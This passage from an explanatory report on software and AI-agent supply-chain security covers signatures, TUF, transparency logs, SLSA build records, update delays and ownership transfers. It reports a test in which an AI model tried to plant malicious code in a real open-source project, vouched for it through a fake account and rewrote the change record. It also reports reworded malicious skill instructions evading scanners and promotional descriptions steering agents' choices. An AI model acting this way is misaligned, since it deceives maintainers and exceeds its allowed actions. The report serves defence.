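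The process rated none of the 94 variants clean, but it rated about 32% of them only "suspicious", and a policy like ClawHub's would have left these available with a warning. The researchers then reworded or rearranged the malicious instructions in four ways. Between 36.5% and 100% of the results avoided being blocked, depending on the method.

Blocking every suspicious skill would have stopped all the plainly worded attacks, but it would also have affected honest authors. The researchers started with 100 popular skills and dropped the 53 that were not in English or failed a check. They don't say how many they dropped for each reason, so the study doesn't provide a false-alarm rate.

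A warning also depends on somebody reading it, and agents can choose skills for themselves. The same study tested how descriptions affect that choice by offering four models pairs of skills that did exactly the same thing, except that one description had an extra sentence promoting the skill. The models chose the promoted skill 77.6% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the sentence had no effect. An attacker who copies a good skill and promotes it more heavily might therefore get many agents to choose the copy without deceiving any person.

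### A model that tried to change someone else's code

In most of these cases a person planned an attack on an agent or its user, but in July 2026 the attacker was an AI model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). When someone challenged the code, the model used a fake account to vouch for it and rewrote the record of its changes.

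The institute says no harm resulted. It had given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally limit the model's use for hacking, so an ordinary user's agent would be less likely to behave this way.

The attacker in the Amazon Q case needed an access token, whereas the model tried to get a similar result by persuading the project's maintainer, who decides which contributions to accept. Many open-source projects have only one or two maintainers, who work unpaid and are glad of help. An agent that can write plausible code and argue for it through several accounts for days could wear them down with little effort. Requiring a second approval would help only if it had to come from someone the project already knows, since the same agent may control the second account.

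## What signatures, logs and build records can prove

Scanners and store reviewers have to judge whether software is harmful, and they are often wrong. Signatures, logs and build records show narrower facts, such as who released a file and whether anyone has altered it since, which software can check with very few false alarms. However, a harmful update can pass nearly all of these checks if its publisher had the right to release it.

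### Publisher signatures

A valid signature proves only that somebody with the publisher's private key signed exactly this package. Requiring a signature stops a thief who has broken into the store account but doesn't have the key, so verified uploads would probably have protected Cyberhaven.

The signature covers only the package. QuickLens and the ShadyPanda extensions downloaded their harmful code after installation, so a valid signature did not protect against it.

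A valid signature also doesn't show that a version is current. Suppose version 1.3 of Tidy Tabs had a flaw that let any website read the user's other tabs, and Ana fixed it in version 1.4. Her signature on 1.3 remains valid. An attacker who controls a café's wireless network could offer 1.3 as an update, and a program that checked only signatures would install it. (Chrome wouldn't, because it installs only higher version numbers.)

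### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a public specification for preventing this and other attacks on software updates. Work on it began in late 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF divides the power to release updates among four roles. According to TUF's *Roles and metadata*, each role has its own keys and signs a small file with an expiry date.

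| Role | What its signed file contains | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys each role may use, and how many must sign | Offline |
| Targets | The fingerprint and size of every file that users may install | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current targets files | Offline if possible |
| Timestamp | The fingerprint of the current snapshot file | Online, so that a program can re-sign it often |

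Suppose Tidy Tabs used TUF. The browser would first download the timestamp file and check its signature and expiry date. It would use that file to find the current snapshot file, and the snapshot file to find the current targets file, which contains the fingerprint of version 1.4. The browser would install the package only if its fingerprint matched.

If the attacker in the café offers an older set of files, the browser rejects them because their version numbers are lower than those it has already received. The attacker could instead keep sending yesterday's files, so that the browser never detects that version 1.4 exists. TUF's *Security* calls this a freeze attack. If the timestamp file is valid for one day, the browser can detect the problem within a day and warn the user. It still can't get the update, since anyone who controls the network can block downloads. The snapshot file prevents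 an attacker from combining files that were never current at the same time, such as a new program and an old, flawed version of a library it needs.

Because the timestamp file expires, even legitimate updates stop if the program that re-signs it breaks down. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this regular re-signing "by far the most controversial part of TUF" and describes the threat it addresses as fairly narrow.

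Separate roles limit what a thief can do with one key. The timestamp key is the most exposed because it has to be online. A thief with only that key can hide new releases until the snapshot file expires, but can't make browsers install anything new. Stolen root keys are much more serious. TUF's specification advises assuming that attackers who obtain enough of them to sign have already installed malware on users' machines, and it calls safe recovery "nearly impossible".

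The targets role can also delegate, for example by letting Ana's key approve Tidy Tabs and nothing else. If Boris wanted to use his own key after buying the extension, the store would have to sign a new file naming that key, and anyone comparing it with the old file would notice the change. If Ana gave him her key instead, nothing in the files would change.

### Two keys out of three

Any TUF role can require several signatures. Suppose Ana has three keys for Tidy Tabs, keeps them in different places and requires two of them for every release. Let p be the chance that a thief steals a particular key in a given year. If p is 5% and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two keys is

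3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.00725

or about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single key and 14.3% if any one of the three could approve a release alone. Requiring all three would reduce the risk to about 0.01%, but losing one key would then stop Ana's updates until she could replace it. With two out of three, she can lose one and carry on.

As with a publisher's other secrets, the thefts may not be independent. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that one infected laptop exposes all three keys. The total risk is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725, or about 1.7%, more than double the 0.725% risk from independent thefts alone.

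A sale is the extreme case, because Ana hands over all three keys at once. Boris can then sign version 1.5 himself, so the keys provide no protection.

Giving one of the three keys to an independent outsider isn't enough if Ana keeps the other two, because Boris gets both and can ignore the outsider. Ana must have only one key, or the rules must require the outsider's signature on every release. The outsider also has to check something before signing. Chrome already requires Google's signature on every package from its store, but Google signs whatever passes review. An outsider would add much more protection by reading each new version, or by refusing to sign after a sale until users had agreed to the new owner. But somebody would have to pay for this work, and urgent security fixes would have to wait for it.

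### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public record of releases designed so that outsiders can detect any deletion or alteration. Each entry might list a package's name, version, fingerprint and signer. The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, repeating the pairing until a single fingerprint covers the whole log.

To prove that Tidy Tabs 1.5 is one of eight entries, the operator needs to send only three other fingerprints. The browser combines them with the fingerprint of version 1.5 and checks that the result matches the log's final fingerprint. A proof for a log with n entries needs about log₂ n fingerprints, so 20 are enough for a million. A similarly short proof shows anyone who kept yesterday's final fingerprint that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

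A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show each to different people. Outside witnesses can make this difficult by comparing the final fingerprints of the logs they are shown and signing the one they have seen.

If the browser accepts only logged releases, a publisher can't secretly send a special version to one user, and a thief can't release a version without leaving a public record. But the log doesn't show whether a version is harmful, and it helps little if nobody checks it. It also wouldn't have exposed the 12 extensions that spied only on users in the United States, because everyone had the same package.

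Browsers already use public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The main extension stores have no comparable log of releases, so researchers rely on daily copies from services such as ChromeStats. A store with such a log could also use it to record every transfer of ownership. This would reveal an ordinary sale even if the buyer kept the old name and keys, but not a sale in which the seller just adds the buyer as an admin.

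### Build records

A build attestation is a provenance record like the one Ana might have attached to Tidy Tabs. It is signed and names the system that built a package, the source code and the instructions. It also contains the package's fingerprint, so nobody can attach it to a different package. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero:

| Level | What it requires | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
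| Build L1 | A record of how the package came about | Very little, because anyone can forge the record |
| Build L2 | A hosted build system that creates and signs the record | Nobody altered the package after the build |
| Build L3 | A build system that also isolates builds from each other and from its signing secrets | Tampering during the build would have required a very difficult attack |

Sigstore, which runs free signing services for open-source software, makes such records easier to sign. The build system proves its identity with a short-lived token, receives a certificate valid for a few minutes, signs the record and adds an entry to a public log. The publisher has no permanent signing key to lose. Trust Wallet's stolen key, by contrast, still worked weeks after it leaked.

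The person or program checking a build record has to know which source and build system to expect. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes rejecting a package if it has no record, if the record lists the wrong source or build system, or if the fingerprint doesn't match. If Chrome's store had applied these checks to Trust Wallet's and Cyberhaven's extensions, it would probably have rejected both harmful versions, since neither came from the publisher's own build system.

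A build record can also reveal that a publisher left harmful code out of the public source. According to SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, it would have revealed that an attacker did this in a harmful release related to the npm package event-stream. A build record would also have shown that The Great Suspender's harmful version didn't match its code on GitHub. The new owner could have avoided the mismatch by putting the harmful code in the public source, but more people might then have read it.

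If Boris can edit the file that names the expected source, he can move Tidy Tabs to a new address and the check will still pass. SLSA recommends that a second person approve changes to that file.

A build record doesn't show how code got into the source. In the Amazon Q case, the attacker added commands to the official source code, so an accurate build record would still have listed the official source. SLSA 1.2, the current version, includes a Source track that covers evidence of who made each change and whether someone else approved it.

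The specification also covers people who approve their own changes through a second account, much as Claude Mythos 5 used a fake account to vouch for its code. SLSA requires publishers to ensure that nobody controls more than one account with the power to approve changes. One suggested solution is to bar robot accounts from contributing or reviewing, or to require more human reviews when they do. The specification has no remedy for a reviewer who approves changes without reading them, or who reads a disguised change and misses the harm.

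### Valid records of a compromised build

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 harmful package versions under the name of TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites. Every one had a valid build record. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how this happened.

TanStack had set up an automated task that ran outsiders' proposed code with the project's own privileges. The attacker proposed a change, and when the task ran it, the code placed harmful files in a cache of reusable files that TanStack's release process also used. During the next release, those files searched the build machine's memory, found the token that identified TanStack and used it to publish packages directly to npm.

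The records correctly named TanStack's source code, its build system and its release instructions. Someone who checked all three would have accepted the packages. The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

Several reports said the packages had met Build L3. According to SLSA, npm's built-in records reach only L2, and a genuine L3 system would have prevented the cache attack by isolating the builds. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but its definition of L3 does require this isolation, so the argument is fair. Still, several reports misapplied the standard, so it may give users false confidence. Reaching L3 on GitHub also requires using shared release instructions, so publishers have to trust whoever controls them.

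A simpler check, an alert for any package published by a failed release run, could have caught the attack within minutes. Both runs that published harmful packages failed because one of TanStack's own tests detected a problem, but by then the packages had already been published.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets a byte-for-byte identical package. Independent groups can then build the package and compare its hash with the official one. If the hashes match, the official package almost certainly corresponds to the source, unless someone has compromised all the build systems in the same way.

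Independent rebuilds would have helped with TanStack. A group with its own build system wouldn't have used the poisoned cache, so its packages would have differed from the official ones. Users could have installed those packages instead.

Making a build reproducible can take work because many tools insert the current time into a package or process files in an unpredictable order. Two builds of the same code may therefore differ even if nobody has tampered with either. Extensions should be easier to reproduce than most programs because they are mostly text, but publishers need to specify the exact version of any tool that compresses their code.

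Reproducible builds don't help against a publisher who is willing to put harmful code in the source. Boris could publish his ten lines on GitHub, and every independent group that built the code would produce the same password-stealing extension.

### Signing the parts of an agent

A skill is a folder of files, so a publisher could sign it like any other package. In early 2026, OpenClaw's marketplace didn't require this, according to Bhardwaj. SkillFortify, Bhardwaj's tool for analysing skills, has a place for signatures in its records but leaves signing to a later version.

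Agents also don't check, after installation, whether a skill's files still match what the user approved. Li and colleagues explain that the approval applies to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its files, so someone who changes the files later inherits the approval.

An agent could fix this, without any action by the publisher, by recording the hash of every file in a skill when Carla approves it and asking her again if any hash changes. Someone who approved one of the copied Paperclip skills before 11 July and later fetched a new version would have been warned about the added setup document. Someone who first installed the skill after that date would have approved the harmful version and received no warning. AIR's skill would also have passed this check, because the web page that changed was outside the folder.

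A program called MCPShield already records hashes of tool servers' settings so that users can detect tampering. An agent could do the same with tool descriptions. If the company behind Carla's bug tracker rewrote a description, the agent would refuse to use the tool until she had approved the new text. But a matching hash shows only that the description is the same. The company could start copying every bug report to a third party without changing the description.

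TUF can deliver any kind of file, so it could distribute skills, prompts and tool descriptions as well as programs. This would protect against outdated copies and the theft of a single key, but the agent would still need a rule for when to ask the user again.

A signature can't make an agent respect the limits declared in a skill. A skill can list the tools it may use. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies this list, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, ignores it. The same signed skill can therefore have different powers in two products from the same company.

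People who run models on their own computers can check signed model files in much the same way. The publisher hashes each file and signs the list of hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in 2025. A valid signature proves that the files are the ones the publisher released, but not how the model will behave. Nobody can read two versions of a model and compare them, as Mosajjal did with an extension, because each version consists of several billion numbers.

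A company can also keep a list of each agent's components and their versions and hashes. CycloneDX, a standard format for such lists, has an extension for AI components, and SkillFortify can produce a list in this format for an agent's skills. The list doesn't show whether a component is safe, and is most useful once somebody has found a harmful one. A company with up-to-date lists could have quickly found which employees had the copied Paperclip skills and needed to delete them.

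### What hardware could prove about a hosted model

Carla can't check a signature on a hosted model because she never receives the model. The company that runs it could sign each answer, but this would prove only that the answer came from the company, not which model produced it or what instructions the model received.

Remote attestation could provide better evidence. It relies on a chip containing a private key that the manufacturer put there and that the company running the server can't read. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. Carla's agent sends the server a random number, so that the server can't reuse an old reply, and the chip signs this number together with the hashes. The agent checks the signature using the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those in a public log. It then encrypts Carla's request so that only that server can read it.

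If the check passes, Carla knows that a genuine chip reported this software. The hashes could also cover the model and the system prompt, and the company could publish the hashes without revealing either. Apple has used a similar design since 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's devices send data only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

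This would be stronger evidence than the statistical tests of a model's answers. If the chip had measured them, the flattering version of GPT-4o would have had a different hash from the version before it, and so would Grok's altered prompt. But a new hash, like those tests, doesn't show whether a change is harmful, and if a company updated its model every week, most users would soon ignore its hashes.

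The user also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody with physical access to the server has extracted the key. A large model may run on many chips, and the measurement would have to cover all of them. The major providers of hosted models generally don't give customers a way to check exactly which model and prompt produced an answer.

### Proofs of what code does

Unlike these controls, a machine-checked proof concerns the program's behaviour. A small, trusted program checks every step of a mathematical argument that the code has a certain property. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the code or the proof, so a valid proof from Boris is worth as much as one from Ana.

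Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The proofs cover 239 test programs built from these libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program will finish without a crash or memory error on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so ordinary testing could not cover them all. The proofs assume a simplified model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system.

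These proofs rule out flaws that an outsider could exploit, but they wouldn't stop Boris, whose ten lines can copy passwords without crashing. Stopping him would take a proof that nothing Tidy Tabs reads from a page leaves the browser. A store could require a new proof with every update, and Boris couldn't supply one for version 1.5. Unlike a signature, this requirement would stop him even though he owns the extension.

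Somebody would have to write down that property precisely, along with a model of how the browser works. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that this has become the hard part now that AI can write the proofs. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with such tasks, but the point is sound. They also describe how the head of Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 write a mathematical description of the Claude Agent SDK. A couple of short prompts led to 16 fixes, although finding bugs this way doesn't prove that none remain.

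Some useful properties are hard to define. "Nothing leaves the browser" would suit a tab organiser but not an email tool, which has to send messages. The postmark-mcp server sent its users' emails as intended but also sent a blind copy to a recipient its developer had added. A proof would have to distinguish that recipient from the ones the users had chosen.

SkillFortify similarly tries to prove that a skill can't use more access than it declares. In Bhardwaj's test on 540 skills, half of them harmful, it raised no false alarms, and the reported score implies that it missed about 20 of the 270 harmful ones. With only 270 harmless skills tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, or around 1,000 false alarms in a registry of 100,000 skills. The guarantee also depends on a simplified model of what skills do, and a proof about a skill's scripts can't establish how a language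 model will interpret the skill's written instructions.

### The controls compared

In the table, "prevented" means that the control blocks the harmful change if everyone uses it properly. "Made visible" means that the control shows the person checking a change they hadn't approved, and they must then decide what to do. The table assumes that a sale includes the seller's keys and source code, that a hijacker has only the store account, and that a compromised build adds harmful code to a release the publisher meant to make. It also assumes that the outside reviewer reads each finished package and notices the harm, which real reviewers often fail to do. The last row applies only to harm that the proved property rules out.

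| Control | Sold extension or skill | Hijacked account | Publisher who turns | Compromised build | Changed hosted prompt or model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher signature | Unaffected | Prevented | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| TUF, with two of the owner's three keys | Unaffected | Prevented | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| TUF, with a required outside reviewer | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Unaffected |
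| Transparency log of releases | Unaffected | Made visible | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Build record, SLSA Build L2 | Unaffected | Prevented | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Build record, SLSA Build L3 | Unaffected | Prevented | Unaffected | Prevented | Unaffected |
| Reproducible build | Unaffected | Made visible | Unaffected | Made visible | Unaffected |
| Fixed hashes for skills and tool descriptions | Made visible | Made visible | Made visible | Made visible | Unaffected |
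| Remote attestation of a hosted model | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Made visible |
| Machine-checked proof with every update | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Unaffected |

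## Deciding when an update is installed

A signature can prove that Boris released version 1.5 of Tidy Tabs, but not that anyone should install it today. Ordinary Chrome users have little say in whether or when they get an update, but employers and the makers of other software can wait a few days, try it on a few machines first, keep the old version until somebody approves the new one, or ask users for consent again.

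### The choices in current software

An administrator can pin a Chrome extension to one version for a whole department, according to Google's guide to the update cycle. A company can also host its own copy of an extension and make Chrome fetch updates from there instead of from the store. It can then review each new version before releasing it, or give it to the IT department a week before everyone else. Administrators can also install extensions that employees can't disable or remove. This makes sense for a security tool, but it also means employees can't turn the tool off if an attacker takes control of its publisher.

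In a staged release, a new version goes to a small share of users first. Google offers this to publishers whose extensions have more than 10,000 users, and they can raise the percentage later without another review. Staging limits how many users an honest mistake reaches, but the publisher sets the percentage, so a hijacker can choose 100%. If the store had limited every update to 1% of users on its first day, Cyberhaven's harmful version would have reached at most about 4,000 of its 400,000 users that day.

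Programmers have recently begun waiting before they install updates. A package manager downloads and updates the code libraries a project uses. Within a six-month period, five package managers for JavaScript added an optional minimum age for new releases, according to Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026). GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes library updates to a project's developers, made a three-day wait its default in July 2026.

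| Software | Delay | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome extensions | None after review | – |
| Extensions for the editor Visual Studio Code | 2 hours | Yes, except for trusted publishers |
| Dependabot | 3 days | Yes, except for security updates |
| npm | Whatever the user sets | No |
| Automatic upgrades from the security company Snyk | 21 days | Yes, and users can't change it |
| Claude Code's stable channel | About a week | No |

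The default matters because few people change it. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot while the delay was still optional. Only 135 turned it on in its first ten months, many of them because of a warning from an automated security checker. None of the 135 later dropped it completely, so the delay apparently caused little trouble.

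Visual Studio Code's exception is harder to justify. Extensions from trusted publishers such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI skip the two-hour wait, which InfoQ (2026) calls a "strange carve-out". A thief who got into one of these companies' accounts could reach a very large number of users with no delay, although the companies may well protect their accounts better than most. Cursor, a coding editor based on Visual Studio Code, also lets teams and individuals delay new installations of extensions, according to a reply to jsimecek in *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*.

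Agents mix these approaches. A Claude Code plugin is a bundle that can include skills and tool servers. Anthropic turns on automatic updates by default for plugins from most of its official marketplaces, but not for those from third-party marketplaces. In its community marketplace, Anthropic screens outside developers' plugins and pins each to a commit, an exact state of the source code.

Pinning to a commit is safer than pinning to a version label, because an attacker can redirect an existing label to different code. *Dependency cooldowns* describes attacks of this kind. They don't trigger an install delay, because no new version appears.

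Claude Code's stable channel has a different weakness. Anthropic warns that a new model may need a newer version of the program than the stable channel offers. In that case, someone who wants the model on its first day must also accept all the other changes in that version without the delay.

### What a delay saves and costs

Waiting gives other people time to discover a harmful update, but it also leaves known flaws open for longer. Let h be the number of harmful updates a company can expect in a year, u(d) the chance that one is still undetected after a delay of d days, and C what it costs the company. Let f be the number of urgent fixes in a year, and H(d) the harm from going without one for d days. The expected yearly loss is

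L(d) = h × u(d) × C + f × H(d)

A hypothetical company expects one harmful update every 50 years, costing $500,000, and four urgent fixes a year. Each day it goes without one of those fixes costs it $200 on average.

| Delay | Chance a harmful update is still undetected | Loss from harmful updates | Loss from late fixes | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
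| 3 days | 30% | $3,000 | $2,400 | $5,400 |
| 14 days | 15% | $1,500 | $11,200 | $12,700 |

A three-day wait is the best of these options, and a 14-day wait is worse than not waiting. Waiting 14 days instead of three reduces the cost of harmful updates by $1,500 but increases the cost of late fixes by $8,800.

The best delay depends heavily on the software. Each day without a fix may cost far more than $200 for a mail server that strangers can attack from anywhere. For a tab organiser, it might cost $20. The total would then be $3,240 with a three-day wait and $2,620 with a 14-day wait, so the longer wait would be better. A single delay for everything on a computer will therefore be wrong for much of it.

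There is little data on the harm caused by installing fixes late. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) examined campaigns by advanced attackers from 2008 to 2020. For a target that installed every update in the month of its release, it put the chance of a successful attack at 22% if the update always arrived before the attack and 58% if the attack came first, almost a fivefold difference in the odds. The analysis measures time in months, so it is little guide to the effect of a three-day delay, but it shows that a slight delay can greatly increase the risk from a capable attacker.

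By contrast, a follow-up essay, *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023), stresses that many updates don't fix security flaws and that the results for some slower strategies are statistically indistinguishable from those for faster ones.

### How quickly people find harmful releases

Attacks on popular code libraries tend to be brief. In September 2025 an attacker published harmful versions of chalk, debug and other npm packages that together have more than 2 billion downloads a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that these versions were available for about two hours. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that a later attack on axios, another widely used package, was discovered in roughly three hours. Even so, half of the organisations Datadog studied used at least one library within a day of its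 release.

The engineer William Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week, so he recommended waiting seven days before installing an update. GitHub reviewed 21 incidents and chose a three-day wait. Tassio (2026) arrived at eight days, using detection dates from GitHub's security advisory database and how often people download the packages.

These estimates roughly agree, but they share a bias. An attack has to be discovered before anyone can time it, and the famous ones hit packages that many experts watch. Malware in less popular packages can last much longer. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a scanner that checked 8,249 new PyPI packages over three months. It found 219 malicious ones that were missing from two major databases, and PyPI confirmed and removed them all. Together they had been downloaded 39,420 times, though many of these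 downloads were probably automated.

### A seven-day delay against the record

The cases already described are a rough test of Woodruff's seven days. The times below are measured from the harmful release to its withdrawal or public exposure.

| Case | Time | Would seven days have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Cline, the coding agent | 8 hours | Yes |
| Cyberhaven | 25 hours | Yes |
| Trust Wallet | At most 2½ days | Yes |
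| postmark-mcp | Up to 9 days | Probably not |
| Copied Paperclip skills | 3 weeks | No |
| The Great Suspender | About 4 months | No |
| ShadyPanda's five extensions | Roughly 18 months | No |

In the first three cases, attackers stole publishing access, and the victims were keen to undo the theft. In the others, users had to wait for an outsider to notice.

A delay depends only on the age of a version, not on how long a publisher like ShadyPanda has behaved well. It also doesn't apply to the code that ShadyPanda's extensions fetched from a server after installation.

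Figures for the whole Chrome store look even worse. In Moreno's data, only 4% of Google's removals came within a week of the offending release and 13% within a month. These figures leave out malware caught within minutes, but suppose that 98% of harmful updates were still undetected after three days and 93% after 14. In the invented example, the yearly loss would then be $10,000 for installing at once, $12,200 with a three-day delay and $20,500 with a 14-day delay. If each day's delay cost $20, as with the tab organiser, the three totals would be within about $400 of each other.

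So the success of delays on npm doesn't guarantee that they will work for extensions. A short delay is still an easy defence against hijacks, particularly for a wallet or a password manager, where users can lose everything within two days. Protecting users against buyers requires faster detection or a rule that applies to the sale itself.

### If everyone waits

If everyone waits to install new releases, perhaps nobody will discover the harmful ones. The programmer Cal Paterson makes a moral version of this objection in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*. He argues that people who wait use everyone else as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" and are safe only because somebody less careful gets hacked first.

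Woodruff answers that security companies detect most of the malware, according to *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026). They earn customers and publicity by finding it early, and they can examine a release without running it on anyone's work computer. He also doubts that everyone will ever wait before installing updates.

There is good evidence that this kind of scanning works on packages. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a scanner on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. The scanner found about two and a half malicious packages a day and raised two false alarms a day, few enough for one person to check easily. Since July 2026, npm has scanned new packages before anyone can install them, and the scan typically takes about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026).

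A five-minute scan can't catch everything. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* predicts that the scan will catch obvious password theft but miss code that waits before it acts. It also predicts trouble with packages that are clean in their first version and add harmful code weeks later. An install delay gives slower tests and human researchers time to examine what the scan passed.

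The objection is stronger for extensions. Nano's users noticed that their browsers were liking Instagram posts, and the first public reports about Trust Wallet concerned thefts that had already happened. If all those users had waited a week to update, the discoveries might have come a week later. Researchers could run new versions in test browsers with dummy accounts and small amounts of cryptocurrency, but they would have to test thousands of updates and could still miss code that works only in certain countries.

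Datadog expects patient attackers to keep their code inactive until the waiting period is over. The delay still has some value against a hijacker who does this, because it gives the real publisher more time to notice the strange release. That benefit disappears when the attacker has bought the extension, because the attacker is then the publisher.

Paterson instead proposes an upload queue, in which the registry holds each release for several days before distributing it. Scanners and volunteers could examine the release in the meantime, and the publisher would get a message that it was coming. The Linux distribution Debian already does something similar, holding most packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version. A queue would also protect people who have never heard of install delays. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better, but he thinks it is hard to take instant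 publishing away from developers who are used to it.

Chrome's store could introduce a queue more easily, since its publishers already expect to wait for review. A three-day hold, with a message to every member of the publisher's account, would have given Cyberhaven a good chance to cancel the release, even at Christmas. The message would not help in Boris's case, because it would go to him and he would want the release to go out.

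In *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, a writer called quad prefers staged releases. If the store randomly chooses the first 1% of users to receive an update, the risk no longer falls mainly on people who don't know how to change a setting. But some users still have to go first, and 1% of a small extension's users may be too few to notice a problem.

### A fast path for security fixes

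Given the formula, an obvious improvement is to delay ordinary updates and install urgent fixes immediately. Dependabot works roughly this way, and still proposes security updates at once, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

The fast path starts only when somebody publishes a security advisory, a notice that describes the flaw. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how soon projects in Maven, a registry for Java packages, adopted releases that fixed flaws. In projects that used Dependabot's security updates, 64% of adoptions came more than 30 days late. In projects that used its version updates, the figure was 42%, because Dependabot proposes those whenever a new release appears. Projects that choose version updates may also be better run, so the setting may not explain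 the whole difference. Even so, a developer who turns off version updates and relies on the fast path may wait a long time for some fixes.

If publishers can label their own releases as urgent, an attacker can use the same label to get malware onto the fast path. Readers of Brockmeier's article debated whether to require a CVE, a public identifier for a known flaw. One pointed out that anybody can issue them. Another replied that a CVE draws attention to a release, which someone hiding malware would want to avoid.

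Boris could satisfy even a strict rule by finding a real flaw in Ana's old code, reporting it, and releasing a version that fixes it and also contains his ten lines. The advisory would be accurate and would urge everyone to update quickly.

If a share a of harmful updates gets onto the fast path, the loss from harmful updates becomes

h × C × (a + (1 − a) × u(d))

while late fixes no longer cost anything, assuming that every real fix gets through at once. With a three-day delay and the earlier numbers, the total is $3,000 if no attacker succeeds and $4,400 if a fifth of them do. Both are below the $5,400 for a delay without a fast path. The advantage disappears once about 34% of harmful updates get through, and attackers would have good reason to push the share up.

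A store could make this harder by having an outsider confirm both the flaw and the fix, and by allowing only small changes on the fast path. A version that adds a feature or contacts a new web address would go through the normal wait. These checks need reviewers who can respond within hours, but in the spring of 2026 some Chrome developers waited weeks for a review.

Nesbitt describes how Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts its delay for a package if the installed version has a published advisory or its publisher has withdrawn it. Cargo, the package manager for Rust, leaves the exception to the developer, who can name one exact new version to install early. This exempts only that version, whereas permanently exempting a trusted package also exempts releases from its next owner.

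### Pausing updates after a sale

A store could stop automatic updates when an extension changes owners. Suppose Chrome's store did this when Ana sold Tidy Tabs. Users would keep her last version, and the browser would tell them that Boris now controlled the extension and ask whether they wanted his updates. Those who said no, or never answered, would not receive version 1.5.

GitHub already applies a milder form of this to accounts. *阻断针对npm和GitHub Actions的供应链攻击* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) reports that a high-impact npm account can't publish for 72 hours after someone changes its email address or logs in with a recovery code. The pause gives the real owner time to object to a theft. After a sale, the former owner won't object, so users would have to decide instead.

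Stopping updates isn't enough if the extension gets its settings from a server, because Boris would probably acquire the server as well. The browser would also have to suspend the extension's permissions. A gentler version would use a setting Chrome already has. Make Tech Easier explains how users can limit an extension to particular websites, or to pages where they click its icon. If the browser switched Tidy Tabs to the click setting after the sale, the extension could no longer read a bank's website unless the user clicked the icon there.

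A frozen version will eventually need security fixes, and without them it becomes a risk. The store could let the old owner's version run for, say, 30 days and then disable it unless the user had agreed to the new owner. This is stricter than Firefox's rule for refused permissions.

### Under New Management

Some users have had a partial substitute, an extension that Frisbie wrote and describes in *Under New Management*. It checks the store listings of a user's other extensions and shows a red badge on its icon if a developer's name, email address or website changes. Frisbie told The Register that buyers want to exploit the existing users "in nearly every case". He gives no count to support this, and Make Tech Easier considers many sales ordinary business.

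*Under New Management*, an extension that watches for neglected extensions, has itself not been updated since April 2024, according to its Chrome Web Store page, which lists 9,000 users. One reviewer there found it "extremely useful" after noticing redirected web traffic. Another wrote in October 2024 that it no longer seemed to work, and a review on Extpose calls it abandoned.

Even a working version can detect only changes that appear in the listing. It would miss a buyer who took over as an admin of Ana's account, and on Edge any listing-based warning could arrive at the same time as the new owner's first version. The badge also doesn't block updates. A store knows about each formal transfer before the buyer can publish, so it could warn people earlier and hold the update.

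This prompt would probably be rare, which weakens the common objection that people who see too many warnings stop reading them. Chaudhry and colleagues found that 11% of ordinary Chrome extensions had changed their developer's name at some point, so someone with ten extensions might see about one prompt in several years. The harder problem is knowing what to answer. Most people have never heard of Ana or Boris, and many would click "accept" to get their tabs back, so the default for people who don't answer matters more than the prompt's wording.

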